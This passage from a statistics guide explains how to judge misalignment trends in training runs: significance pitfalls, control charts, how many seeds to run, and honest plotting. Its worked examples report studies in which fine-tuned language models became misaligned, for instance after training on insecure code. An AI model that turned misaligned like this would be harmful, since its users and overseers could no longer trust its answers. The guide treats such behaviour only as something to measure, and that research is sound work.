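These problems can arise even when a researcher runs only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish deliberate fishing, where someone runs many tests and reports the best, from a single test whose details depend on the data. One of their examples is a study of men's arm circumference and views on redistributing wealth. The result for American students became significant after the researchers removed two survey questions that fitted poorly with the others. Removing them may have been sensible, but the researchers might not have done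 it if the full survey had given a clear result.

Someone analysing a training run makes many such decisions. Excluding the first five checkpoints as a warm-up seems reasonable if the curve starts high and falls before it climbs, but nobody would have thought of it if the curve had climbed from the start. Counting the tests doesn't account for choices that depend on the data in this way. The American Statistical Association's statement on *p*-values says that readers need to know how many analyses researchers conducted. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, adds that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have done with different data. That is hard to reconstruct afterwards, which is one reason to fix the analysis in advance.

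### Why significant drifts tend to be exaggerated

Selection also distorts the estimated size of a drift. With a standard error of 3.2 points, a measured drift has to reach 6.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the true lasting rise is 3.0 points, only about 15% of runs will reach that threshold, and they will all show at least twice the true rise. On average they will show about 8 points, or 2.7 times that rise.

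Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. They also calculate how often a significant result has the wrong sign. Their main example has a standard error of 3.3 points, almost the same as in the constructed run. A survey found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%, a significant difference of 8 points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that the true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average. If the true difference were 0.1 points, a significant result would have the wrong sign 46% of the time.

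Exaggeration nearly disappears when a study is precise enough. The average exaggeration is only 12% when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, which is Kaplan's minimum detectable drift. In the example's run, an effect that large would be a lasting rise of 9 points.

The original article on Type S and M errors recommends calculating them both before and after a study. Gelman later said he would not use these calculations in practice and values them mainly as rhetoric, which Lakens (2025) finds odd in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*. The results depend entirely on the assumed true effect, so researchers who take that effect from their own curve learn nothing new. The calculations are still useful for planning, because a team that sees a significant drift of 8 points and designs its next experiment to detect 8 points will probably make the experiment too small.

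Low power also makes a significant result less credible. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) proposes reporting the odds that a rejection of "no effect" is correct. Before the data arrive, these odds are the prior odds multiplied by the power and divided by the false alarm rate. In the example, they come to 0.43 × 0.15 / 0.05, or about 1.3. If the researchers had decided before the run to announce any significant trend, they could have expected only about 56% of such announcements to be right.

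### When the test finds nothing

Because of the same low power, *z* = 0.93 doesn't rule out drift. A run like this would miss a lasting rise of 3.0 points 85% of the time. The 95% confidence interval of −3.3 to +9.3 points includes zero, but also a rise that would nearly double the misalignment rate.

To show that there is no *important* trend, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose the smallest change that would matter, say 5 points in either direction, and then test two hypotheses, that the lasting rise is 5 points or more and that the lasting fall is 5 points or more. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that any trend is smaller than 5 points. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

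The example's 90% interval runs from −2.3 to +8.3. The researchers can reject a fall of 5 points (*p* = 0.006) but not a rise of 5 (*p* = 0.27), so they can't tell whether the trend is smaller than 5 points. This run could never have shown that it was, because the interval would have extended 5.3 points in each direction even around a flat line. A run twice as long would have a standard error of about 2.3 points for the total drift, which is small enough for a flat line to show that any trend was smaller than 5 points.

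Researchers have to base the margin on the consequences of a change, such as the highest misalignment rate they would accept in a released model. If they choose the margin after seeing the interval, they can always make it wide enough to contain the interval. When only a rise would matter, they can leave out the test for a fall.

### Acting on a weak trend

How sure researchers need to be depends on what they plan to do. A check is worth its cost if

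(chance that it finds a real problem) × (cost of missing the problem) > cost of the check

Suppose missing a real rise in misalignment would be fifty times as bad as having to evaluate the two end checkpoints again. The check is then worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of finding such a rise. The researchers' estimate was 30% before they saw the curve and 40% after, both far above that threshold. The main reason to run the check is that missing a rise would be so much worse than repeating the evaluation. The weak trend mainly helps them decide which run to look at first.

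Publishing a claim requires much stronger evidence. If the researchers want no more than one in twenty of their claims to be wrong, they need odds of 19 to 1. Starting from odds of 0.43, that takes a likelihood ratio of 44, nearly thirty times what this curve can provide. They could reasonably spend an afternoon on further evaluations and still write nothing about a trend.

A check is also worth running only if its result could change what the team does next. If the team will discard the model either way, more evaluations are a waste.

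### Alarm rules

Teams that monitor many runs can't decide afresh at every checkpoint whether to investigate, so they need a rule for when to look more closely. Factories have used such rules since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart developed the control chart. Wieringa (1998) explains in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data* that the chart separates the ordinary variation of a process from changes with a specific cause. It raises an alarm when a point falls more than three standard deviations from the normal level. With independent, bell-shaped noise, this happens by chance about once in 370 points, so about 13% of runs with 50 checkpoints would have at least one false alarm.

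A Shewhart chart detects sudden jumps well but is slow to detect small shifts. If the level rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the next alarm comes after 44 points on average, which is almost the whole run.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is faster because it adds up small deviations. Let *zₜ* be the distance of point *t* from the normal level, in standard deviations. The chart for rises tracks

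*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *zₜ* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *Sₜ* exceeds a limit *h*. A second sum does the same for falls. The formula is closely related to the likelihood ratio. For a shift of *δ* standard deviations, the logarithm of one point's likelihood ratio is *δ*(*zₜ* − *δ*/2). With *k* = *δ*/2, the chart therefore adds up evidence for the shift and starts again from zero whenever the total turns negative. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this choice of *k* detects a shift of size *δ* faster than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms.

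With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a CUSUM chart raises a false alarm every 465 points on average and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 points, according to SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software. Starting the sum at 2.5 instead of zero shortens the delay to about 6 points for a shift present from the start, but makes false alarms slightly more frequent, at one every 430 points on average.

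A gradual drift takes longer to detect. If the researchers knew that the normal misalignment rate was 8.5% and used the scatter of 3.0 points as the standard deviation, the example's drift alone would not push the sum past 5 until checkpoint 48.

These false-alarm rates all assume independent measurements, and wander can raise them greatly. Many control charts estimate the standard deviation from successive differences. In the example, this gives 2.3 points instead of 3.0, so the Shewhart limits are 7.0 points from the normal level instead of 9.0. About 2% of checkpoints in a trendless run would fall outside these limits, an average of one false alarm per 50-checkpoint run.

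Using the full scatter of 3.0 points solves this problem for the Shewhart chart. Wieringa shows that positively autocorrelated points then take longer on average to trigger a false alarm than independent points do, but real shifts also take longer to detect. After he tightened the limits to restore the original false-alarm rate, the chart performed almost as well at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 as it did with independent points, but considerably worse at 0.9.

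Allowing for the full scatter isn't enough for a CUSUM chart, because the chart adds up neighbouring points that wander has pushed the same way. Over a long stretch, this inflates the variance of the sum by the same factor of five as in the slope test, so false alarms would be much more frequent than one in 465. *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation* studies this kind of series, an autocorrelated process measured with error. The remedy is to simulate trendless runs with the estimated noise and raise *h* until only an acceptable share of them trigger the alarm.

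How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. The manual for the statistical software SAS lists "economic design" as one of three ways to set up a CUSUM chart, alongside choosing the average time between alarms and choosing the error probabilities. If an alarm only starts an automatic evaluation of one checkpoint, a false alarm in every second run may be fine. If it stops training, the team will want far fewer.

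### What to do after each result

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| One point is far outside the limits | Evaluate that checkpoint again and check the logs for a change of grader or server |
| The trend is unclear and the interval includes a change that would matter | Evaluate the end checkpoints again, then extend the run |
| The trend is clear in this run and the team plans to reuse the recipe | Repeat the run with new seeds |
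| The interval excludes every change that would matter | Drop the matter and keep logging |
| The trend is unclear and the budget is spent | Report the interval and leave the question open |

The constructed example belongs in the second row. Once the re-evaluation confirms that checkpoints 1 and 50 differ, a team that only has to choose which to release can take the earlier one if it performs well enough at its task.

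If the team wants to keep training, it should choose the run's new length beforehand. If the line kept rising at the same rate up to checkpoint 100, *z* would reach about 2.6, and the maximum likelihood ratio would grow from 1.5 to about 32. Someone who initially put the probability of a lasting trend in this run at 30% could then raise it to as much as 93%.

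## Repeating the run: what to vary and how many seeds

Even a much longer run can't settle claim C, that the recipe produces the trend. All its checkpoints share one history, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence about the recipe.

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this mistake pseudoreplication in 1984. Someone who fertilises one pond, leaves another alone and takes fifty water samples from each knows both ponds well, but still has only one pond per treatment. Any difference between the ponds may have existed before one was fertilised.

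For claim C, each run counts as one data point. Researchers reduce the run to a single number, such as the drift of its fitted line or the change between its first and last checkpoints, and do the statistics on those numbers. More checkpoints and prompts make each number more precise but don't increase the sample size.

Suppose the recipe in the constructed example produces no trend on average, but the fitted drift varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The slope test that assumes independent points would still be significant at the 5% level in about 35% of runs. With 500 checkpoints per run instead of 50, that would rise to about 76%, because adding checkpoints shrinks the calculated standard error but barely changes the differences between runs.

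### What a new run should change

A new run should redraw everything that was random in the old one, which in reinforcement learning includes the answers the model samples during training. Repeating a run with the same seed can add no new information. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, retrained small game-playing agents with three of their old seeds, and the final weights were identical bit for bit.

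If the claim is about a kind of data rather than one particular file, each run also needs a fresh sample of training examples, because a new seed only reorders the same ones.

Everything else should stay fixed, including the software. Verma found that a library update had kept one result from reproducing. Teams that compare two recipes should also avoid training all of one recipe's runs first and all of the other's a month later. Reveron-Fonseca avoided this by shuffling the order of the recipes within each seed.

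### How many runs

Let *δ* be the average change that the researchers want to detect and *σ* the standard deviation of the change between runs. The number of runs they need is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the change. With *δ* and *σ* both at 3.0 points, the formula gives 7.8, which rounds up to 8 runs. The formula assumes *σ* is known, but the researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs. Using the *t*-distribution to allow for this raises the number to 10.

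A comparison with a control recipe needs more runs, because both averages are uncertain. The formula's result doubles to 16 runs per arm (the runs that share one recipe), or 17 with the *t*-distribution. The table lists the *t*-based numbers for other average rises, assuming a between-run standard deviation of 3.0 points.

| Average rise (points) | Runs, one recipe | Runs per arm, against a control |
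|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 34 | 64 |
| 3.0 | 10 | 17 |
| 6.0 | 5 | 6 |

The ten runs have to be new and can't include the run that raised the question if the team picked that run because its curve went up.

Most of the 3.0 points would be noise from within the runs. In the simulation of trendless runs, fitted drifts had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the lasting trends would have a standard deviation across seeds of only √(3.0² − 2.8²) = 1.1 points. Removing all evaluation noise from every curve would reduce the number of runs needed by only about a tenth, because wander causes most of the 2.8 points.

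A quicker check is to count how many runs drift up and how many drift down. If a run without a trend is equally likely to drift either way, the chance that three runs all drift the same way is 2 × (1/2)³, or 1 in 4. The chance is about 6% for five runs and 3% for six, so a unanimous result needs at least six runs to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level.

Counting the runs that rose doesn't require an estimate of *σ*, but it leaves out how far each run moved. If the recipe raises the rate by 3.0 points on average and *σ* is 3.0, the rate will rise in a single run 84% of the time, but in all six runs only 35% of the time. A *t*-test on the same six drifts would detect the rise about half the time, and with three runs only 18% of the time.

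### Which standard deviation the formula needs

Verma insists that *σ* must be the spread of one configuration's results across seeds. Variation between checkpoints, the sampling error of a finite test set and the spread across prompts measure different things. With a between-seed standard deviation of 5 points, he calculates that a team needs 16 runs per arm to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for a gain of 3 and 99 for a gain of 2. In the caption of one table he calls a 5-point gain defensible with three seeds, but in the table itself he rates that case only "suggestive". 16 is the better figure, because three runs per arm would detect such a gain only about one time in six.

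Heineman and colleagues found that the noise in a model's last checkpoints correlates closely with the noise between seeds. This need not contradict Verma's rule, because the correlation only shows which benchmarks are noisier than others. Choosing a seed count requires knowing the size of the noise in one metric, and any error in that size is squared in the seed count.

Suppose benchmarks typically differ in noise by a factor of 2.5, and checkpoint noise explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of seed noise. A team that knew the conversion factor between the two kinds of noise would still typically misjudge a single benchmark's seed noise by a factor of 1.4, and therefore the number of runs it needs by a factor of 2. A team that assumed the two noises were equal could be much further off.

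In the constructed example, the scatter and the between-run standard deviation are both 3.0 points by coincidence. If the 50 points were independent, the scatter would be the same, but the fitted drifts would vary by only 1.4 points between runs, and 5 runs would be enough. If the wander were the random walk from the lag plot, the scatter would look almost the same, but the drifts would vary by 9 points or more, and the researchers would need over 70 runs.

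Researchers can also try to lower *σ*. In one of Verma's comparisons, a model with 4-bit weights had about a third of the between-seed standard deviation of the 16-bit version, which cut the required runs from 56 to six or seven. However, the ratio of two standard deviations is very imprecise unless each is estimated from many seeds.

### Three seeds of a Greek reasoning model

Many teams compare recipes for months before they measure how much the seed matters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes one such case. The team was fine-tuning open models to reason in Greek, and when accuracy failed to improve, they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a test of 1,000 questions.

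The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 6.2 points, about the same as their largest effect, 6.3. By their formula, a 90% chance of detecting that effect would take about 11 seeds per arm, and an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both were more than they could run.

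Even those counts are very uncertain, because the standard deviation comes from only three runs. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, as they note, and with their formula that range gives anything from 3 to about 400 seeds per arm for the 6.3-point effect. Three seeds were therefore too few to plan the next experiment, though they were enough to show that single-run comparisons were unsafe.

The low score also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary jitter. In that run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt specified, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and the score on logic questions dropped by about 20 points. If a third of all runs fail like this, the average describes neither the good runs nor the bad ones, and it is more useful to estimate the failure rate. Three good runs in a row would not rule out a failure rate of one third, because they would still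 happen 30% of the time at that rate.

Other metrics varied little across the same three runs. The median length of the model's reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words, and nearly all of the reasoning was in Greek in every run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the share of Greek was at its ceiling and could hardly vary, so the lengths are better evidence of stability. A team therefore has to measure between-run variation separately for each metric, because its misalignment rate may vary across seeds even if its internal reading is stable.

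### Thirty seeds, with the noise taken apart

Reveron-Fonseca's experiment was large enough to separate the sources of variation. It compared two small neural networks, one with memory and one without, at finding a ball in a partly visible grid world. Both networks trained on the same 30 seeds, and every saved checkpoint then played the same maps three more times. The maps correspond to the prompts in a misalignment test. The network with memory succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps and the other on 58.9%.

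For a comparison on a fixed set of *M* maps, each played *R* times, the variance of the gap from one seed to the next is

*V* = *σ*²(seed) + *σ*²(seed × map)/*M* + *σ*²(noise)/(*MR*)

The first term is the real difference between seeds. The middle term arises because a map that is easy for one seed's agent may be hard for another's, and the last term comes from luck in a single game. Repeated evaluation shrinks only the last term, while a larger set of maps shrinks the last two. More seeds reduce all three, because averaging over *n* seeds divides all of *V* by *n*.

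The best use of a budget depends on which term is largest, and that varied with the metric. The table shows Reveron-Fonseca's calculations of how many paired seeds are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap.

| Metric and size of gap | One evaluation per run | Three evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Final success, 5 points | 43 | 36 |
| Final success, 10 points | 11 | 9 |
| Final success, 20 points | 3 | 3 |
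| Share of runs that "acquired" the task, 10 points | 93 | 46 |

Evaluation noise made up only 25% of *V* for final success, so more evaluations only slightly reduced the number of seeds needed. A run was labelled "acquired" if its success rate passed a threshold at two checkpoints in a row. For the network with a memory, 76% of the variance in this label came from evaluation noise, and evaluating the same checkpoints again changed the label for 8 of the 30 runs. Labelling misalignment curves as "emerged" or "did not emerge" risks the same problem.

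A claim about new maps adds another term, *σ*²(map)/*M*, which more seeds cannot reduce if every run uses the same maps. With 64 maps, even unlimited seeds would not give an estimate of the memoryless network's success on new maps that is accurate to within 5 points. A misalignment study that used Rao and colleagues' eight questions would have a similar limit.

The seed counts come from networks with a few thousand weights playing one simple game, and there's no reason to expect the same numbers for a language model. The method needs only a few pilot runs, each evaluated several times.

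### Misalignment curves on two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest replication of emergent misalignment so far. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two seeds for all but one model. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 sentences three times, and a grader scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored than the secure one for four of the models.

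| Model | One seed | Other seed | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (*p* < 0.001) | 4.42 (*p* < 0.001) | Misaligned on both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (*p* < 0.001) | 1.21 (*p* < 0.001) | Misaligned on both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (*p* = 0.205) | 2.29 (*p* = 0.010) | Misaligned on one seed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.37 (*p* = 0.038) | Not misaligned |

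Counting significant seeds is a misleading way to measure how much the seeds disagree. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, one result is significant and the other isn't, but they are only 0.7 standard errors apart, based on the standard errors implied by the *p*-values, so they agree well. The Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct results disagree more clearly. They point in opposite directions and are 2.8 standard errors apart, though the verdict is a plain "no".

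These *p*-values compare the individual answers of two finished models, so they only test claim A. If the unit of analysis is the run, each model has two data points. A *t*-test on the two results for DeepSeek-V3.1 gives *p* = 0.11, despite a very large effect, because two runs give a very imprecise estimate of the variation between runs.

Pooling the seed differences from the eleven models with two seeds each gives a between-seed standard deviation of about 0.53 points on the 10-point scale. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.1's average of 3.74 is about ten standard errors from zero. The calculation assumes that seeds matter equally in every model, which is doubtful because a model that hardly changes has little room to vary. Still, the pooled figure is a reasonable first estimate for a team with many recipes and few runs of each.

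Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked the curves during training, which lasted about 40 steps. For each run, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly worse than the secure one. This was step 8 on both seeds for DeepSeek-V3.1, but step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other for Qwen3-235B. (They give the checkpoint interval as five steps, but these stopping points are all multiples of four.) Misalignment appeared in both Qwen runs, but a team that had picked step 24 from one run would have stopped the other 12 steps too late.

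In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao and colleagues test whether an internal signal recurs. Turner and colleagues had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the path of the adapter, the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds. Rao and colleagues measured the turn at each step as the cosine between two displacements, from the adapter's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back. They found a spike near step 200 of the first phase of training on risky advice. The spike didn't match the rise in misaligned answers, and it didn't return when they trained the model on risky advice again after a phase of sound advice.

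This is good evidence against using the spike as a general alarm. It is weaker evidence about whether the spike is reproducible, because the later phase started from a model that had already been through two rounds of training, and a turn that happens only once in a model's history would not recur there either. Repeating the first phase with new seeds would test reproducibility directly.

### Errors that every run repeats

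Agreement between runs can't expose a flaw they all share. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw scores on common-sense questions fall by about 3.0 points in all 12 fine-tuned models. If rises and falls were equally likely, all 12 scores would move in the same direction about once in 2,000 times. When they asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the fall became a rise of 1.7 points. Fine-tuning had changed how the models wrote their answers without reducing their common sense, and the original scoring penalised all 12 in the same way.

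Ten seeds would not have exposed Rao and colleagues' mismatch in answer lengths either, because all ten would probably have shown the same misleadingly fast recovery.

### Designs for a small budget

Ten full runs are too expensive for many teams, and the alternatives all give up something.

The most useful addition is often a control run that has the same seed and data order and differs only in the suspected cause. In Schreiber and Goldstein's work on GPT-4o, the original model scored 91.8% on alignment, the version trained on secure code 90.4% and the version trained on insecure code 77.0%. Without the control, they would have attributed the whole 14.8-point drop to the insecure code, although training on secure code also produced a drop of 1.4 points. For reinforcement learning, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a control with random rewards. The share of answers that ignored the requested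 format fell from 24% to 2.5% under the real reward and stayed flat under the random one.

Matching the seeds can also reduce the number of runs needed, if a seed that raises the metric under one recipe tends to raise it under the other. If paired runs have correlation *ρ*, the variance of their difference is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). At *ρ* = 0.5, the constructed example would need 10 runs per arm instead of 17.

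Teams shouldn't count on matched seeds to reduce the number of runs they need. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, the two networks had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds, which would give their difference a standard deviation of 12.0 if the results were uncorrelated. The published seed counts imply about 11.7, so pairing barely reduced the noise. Two fine-tunes of one language model share more than those two networks did, but small differences between runs can grow quickly. Matching seeds requires no extra runs, but teams should assume no correlation when deciding how many runs to budget for, until a few pairs have shown one.

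Restarting several copies from a saved checkpoint takes less compute than training each one from the beginning. Ten copies that start halfway through take as much compute as five full runs, but for claim C they still count as one training history.

Smaller models take even less compute, but they may not show the effect at all. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment on both seeds only in models with at least 235 billion parameters, so a flat curve in an 8-billion-parameter model would have been weak evidence about the large ones. Sometimes the test has to change with the model. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) studied models that learned to write programs that were correct but too slow. A trade-off between speed and correctness appeared only on hard problems in their 32-billion-parameter model but began at medium difficulty in the 7-billion-parameter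 model. A team should use the smallest model in which it has already seen the effect.

In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues trained separate runs from one starting checkpoint using six versions of the reward, each of which ignored tests above a different input size. The stricter the reward, the fewer programs failed for being too slow and the more failed for giving wrong answers. A trend this consistent across versions is unlikely to arise by chance, even with only one run per version.

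For misalignment, a team could train five runs with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% risky examples and fit a line through the five drifts. Training only at 0 and 100% would measure the difference between those extremes equally well with about half as many runs, but it wouldn't show whether 50% risky examples have about half the effect of 100%.

Old runs can also help. The one accuracy effect that survived in the Greek study was a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it across 15 separately trained models, and their permutation test gave *p* = 0.0008. Pooling old runs is risky if the runs that include the factor being tested also differ from the rest in some other way.

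### A single confirmatory run

If the team can do only one more run, it should preregister the test by writing down beforehand which metric it will use, over which steps, in which direction it expects a change, and how large a change would count. The choice of metric and window can change which method ranks first. In one of Verma's comparisons of training methods, the method with the best accuracy at step 40 ranked fourth by highest reward over 100 steps.

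The minimum effect size matters too. Before the main comparison, Reveron-Fonseca had set a gap of at least 15 points as the requirement for supporting an advantage of memory over a memoryless network of the same size that could see the clock. The measured gap was 3.3 points, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.041. The verdict was therefore "not supported", although without the threshold this would have passed as a significant finding in favour of memory.

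One new run still can't provide much evidence. Suppose the team is testing whether the recipe raises the rate by 3.0 points on average or has no average effect, and the standard deviation between runs is 3.0 points in either case. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require a rise of 4.9 points, and the new run would reach that only 26% of the time even if the recipe did raise the rate by 3.0 points on average.

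Judged by direction alone, a rise in the new run has a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.50 = 1.7, and a fall has one of 0.16/0.50 = 0.3. Someone who began at 50% would move to 63% after a rise and to 24% after a fall, so a fall would be more informative. Three rises in three new runs would bring the probability to 83%.

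## Plotting and reporting the curve

Many readers will look at the plot of a training run and skip the statistics. In the constructed example, the 3.0-point rise can look alarming or disappear when the same 50 points are plotted, depending on the axis, the smoothing and what the shaded band represents.

### Raw points and error bars

The plot should start with the unsmoothed scores, one dot per checkpoint, each with an error bar for evaluation noise. In the example, a bar of one standard error extends 2.1 points above and below the dot, and a 95% interval extends 4.2 points. Symmetric bars like these fail when misaligned answers are rare. With 2 misaligned answers in 200, the 95% bar runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, and with none it has zero length, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, gives 0.3% to 3.6% for 2 misaligned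 answers and 0% to 1.9% for none.

The bars also provide a rough check for wander. With 95% intervals, the fitted line would miss only two or three of the 50 bars if evaluation noise caused all the scatter. In the example, it misses about eight.

The caption should say if every checkpoint answered the same prompts, because the jaggedness of the curve then does not show the noise from prompt sampling. Wang made that noise visible by resampling the 500 software-repair tasks and redrawing his two training curves. In an unpaired analysis, the run that had trailed came out ahead on many of the resampled sets. He also found that when two models answer the same questions, the standard error of their difference is usually about as large as that of one model's score, so readers can compare the gap between two such curves with one curve's error bar.

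### The noise floor as a band

Readers can't interpret a shaded band labelled "noise" without a caption describing what the researchers repeated to measure it. In the example, the band could extend 2.1 points either way (based on evaluating one checkpoint again), 2.3 (based on differences between neighbouring checkpoints) or 3.0 (based on scatter around the fitted line). Scatter is the best choice for a plot of one whole run because it includes wander. The band then covers 7% to 13%, and about a third of the dots should fall outside it by chance.

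A fitted line that stays inside this band doesn't rule out a trend. The example's line, from 8.5% to 11.5%, stays inside, but the same line through 500 independent points would too, and there the trend would have a *z* of 6.5. The plot should therefore also give the interval for the drift.

### The vertical axis

Plotting software usually fits the axis to the data, so a drift looks smaller when the data are noisier. In the example, the raw values span about 14 percentage points, and the drift takes up a fifth of the plot's height. If the researchers plotted only a heavily smoothed curve, the axis would shrink to 5 or 6 percentage points and the drift would take up about half the height.

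It is better to base the axis range on the size of change that would matter. If a metric starts at 10% and the team would act on a change of 5 points, an axis from 0% to 20% leaves room for that change in either direction, and dashed lines at 5% and 15% mark the thresholds. An internal reading has no natural scale, but researchers can draw a horizontal line at the reading of a model they know to be misaligned. Plots that readers will compare need the same axis range.

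### Several runs and a control

If there are several runs, each seed should have its own thin line, with the control runs in another colour on the same axes. An average can hide differences between runs. Liu and colleagues report that after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred tigers, their Qwen students chose tigers 16.1 ± 25.9% of the time (mean ± standard deviation). A band of one standard deviation around that mean would extend below zero. If the figures came from three runs, they would fit two runs near 1% and one near 46%, which separate lines would have shown.

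If misalignment appears at different steps in different runs, as it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's two Qwen3-235B runs, averaging the runs also makes the change look more gradual than it was in any of them.

When a plot shows an average with a band, the caption has to name the kind of band and the number of runs. The table shows how far each kind extends on either side of the average for runs whose drifts have a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

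| Band | Five runs (points) | Twenty runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation across runs | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 95% prediction interval for one further run | 9.1 | 6.4 |

With five runs, the widest of the four bands is seven times as wide as the narrowest, though all four come from the same data. A reader who mistakes a standard error for a 95% interval will think the average is nearly three times as precise as it is. The usual shortcut of doubling the standard error also gives too small a value here, 2.7 points instead of 3.7.

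Liu and colleagues label one of their bands "pointwise" 95% intervals, which means the 95% applies to each step separately. Across 50 checkpoints, two or three such intervals should miss the true value even if nothing is wrong. Liu and colleagues label another band as standard deviations, but its caption doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't convert it into a standard error without looking elsewhere.

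### What smoothing does to a curve

Training dashboards often smooth curves with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score *xₜ* with the previous smoothed value *yₜ*₋₁. With a weight of 0.9,

*yₜ* = 0.9 *yₜ*₋₁ + 0.1 *xₜ*

Suppose the scores contain independent noise with variance *v*. Once the smoothed variance *V* has settled, it satisfies

*V* = 0.81 *V* + 0.01 *v*

so *V* is 0.053 *v*, and the standard deviation falls to 23% of its original size. Each smoothed value also contains nine tenths of the one before it, which gives neighbours a correlation of 0.9.

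Smoothing therefore makes the points look much more precise without adding any information. A slope test that treats the smoothed points as independent uses only 23% of the true scatter, so it overstates *z* by a factor of up to 1/0.23 = 4.4. The correction for autocorrelated noise gives the same factor at a correlation of 0.9. In the constructed example, smoothing removes less of the noise because the wander is already slow, and the scatter falls only from 3.0 to about 1.3 points. The same test would still give a *z* of roughly 4, when the correct value is 0.93.

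The smoothed curve also reacts late. On a steady trend it trails by nine checkpoints, and after a sudden jump it needs about seven to cover half the distance. A team that reads the onset of misalignment from such a curve will place it too late. The average also usually begins at the first score, so if that score happened to be 4 points too low, the curve would climb back over the next twenty checkpoints and a run with no trend would seem to rise.

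Averaging a random series can even produce oscillations that the original data did not have, which Mahon and Davies (2009), in *The Meaning of Slutsky*, call the Slutsky–Yule effect. The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky showed this in 1927 with the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery. In the English version, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, Slutzky (1937) replaced each digit with the sum of ten consecutive digits. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so their correlation is 0.9, the same as with the exponential average above. He plotted a section of the result beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two looked strikingly alike.

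Smoothing can turn noise in a training curve into slow waves that are easy to mistake for phases of learning. Fifty independent scores cross their average about 25 times, but after smoothing with a weight of 0.9 they cross it only about seven times, which looks like three or four waves.

Pollock (2014), in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, argues that smoothing does not create cycles, because random noise already contains fluctuations of every frequency and a filter only strengthens some and weakens the rest. The mathematics is right, but it matters little when reading a training curve, since a wave that smoothing has picked out of random noise still does not help predict what the model will do next. Pollock also points out that a filter that reaches equally far forwards and backwards does not shift peaks in time. A centred average would therefore remove the delay, but only after the run,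 because it needs later scores.

Smoothing can still give a better estimate of the model's current misalignment rate than the last point alone. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging late checkpoints improved some predictions. In the constructed example, one raw score typically misses the model's true rate by 2.1 points, while an exponential average with a weight of 0.6 misses it by 1.4. With a weight of 0.9, the error rises to 1.8 because the average gives old checkpoints too much influence.

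Smoothing is useful for looking at the curve, but statistical tests should use the raw points. The plot can show the smoothed curve on top of those points, with the smoothing weight in the caption, but the curve should never replace them.

### How well people judge trends by eye

People are fairly good at judging whether noisy data trend up or down. In *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics* (2023), 3,943 participants made this judgment about a series of noisy graphs. Their answers followed an S-shaped function of the slope's *t*-value, and they took account of steepness, noise and the number of points. They were no slower with more points, which suggests that they took in all the points as a whole.

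That skill may mislead them on a training curve. The usual *t*-value assumes independent points, so if people judge a curve with wander in the same way, they will respond to the example's uncorrected value of 2.1 rather than the corrected 0.93. Judging direction is also easier than judging significance. *A randomized trial in a massive online open course* concludes that people don't know what a statistically significant relationship looks like, but can learn.

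Ciccione (2022) found that adults judging a trend by eye do not spontaneously discard outliers, and that outliers bias their judgment even when they are told to ignore them. One odd checkpoint near the end of a run can therefore distort a reader's impression of the whole curve. Researchers should mark such a checkpoint on the plot rather than delete it without saying so.

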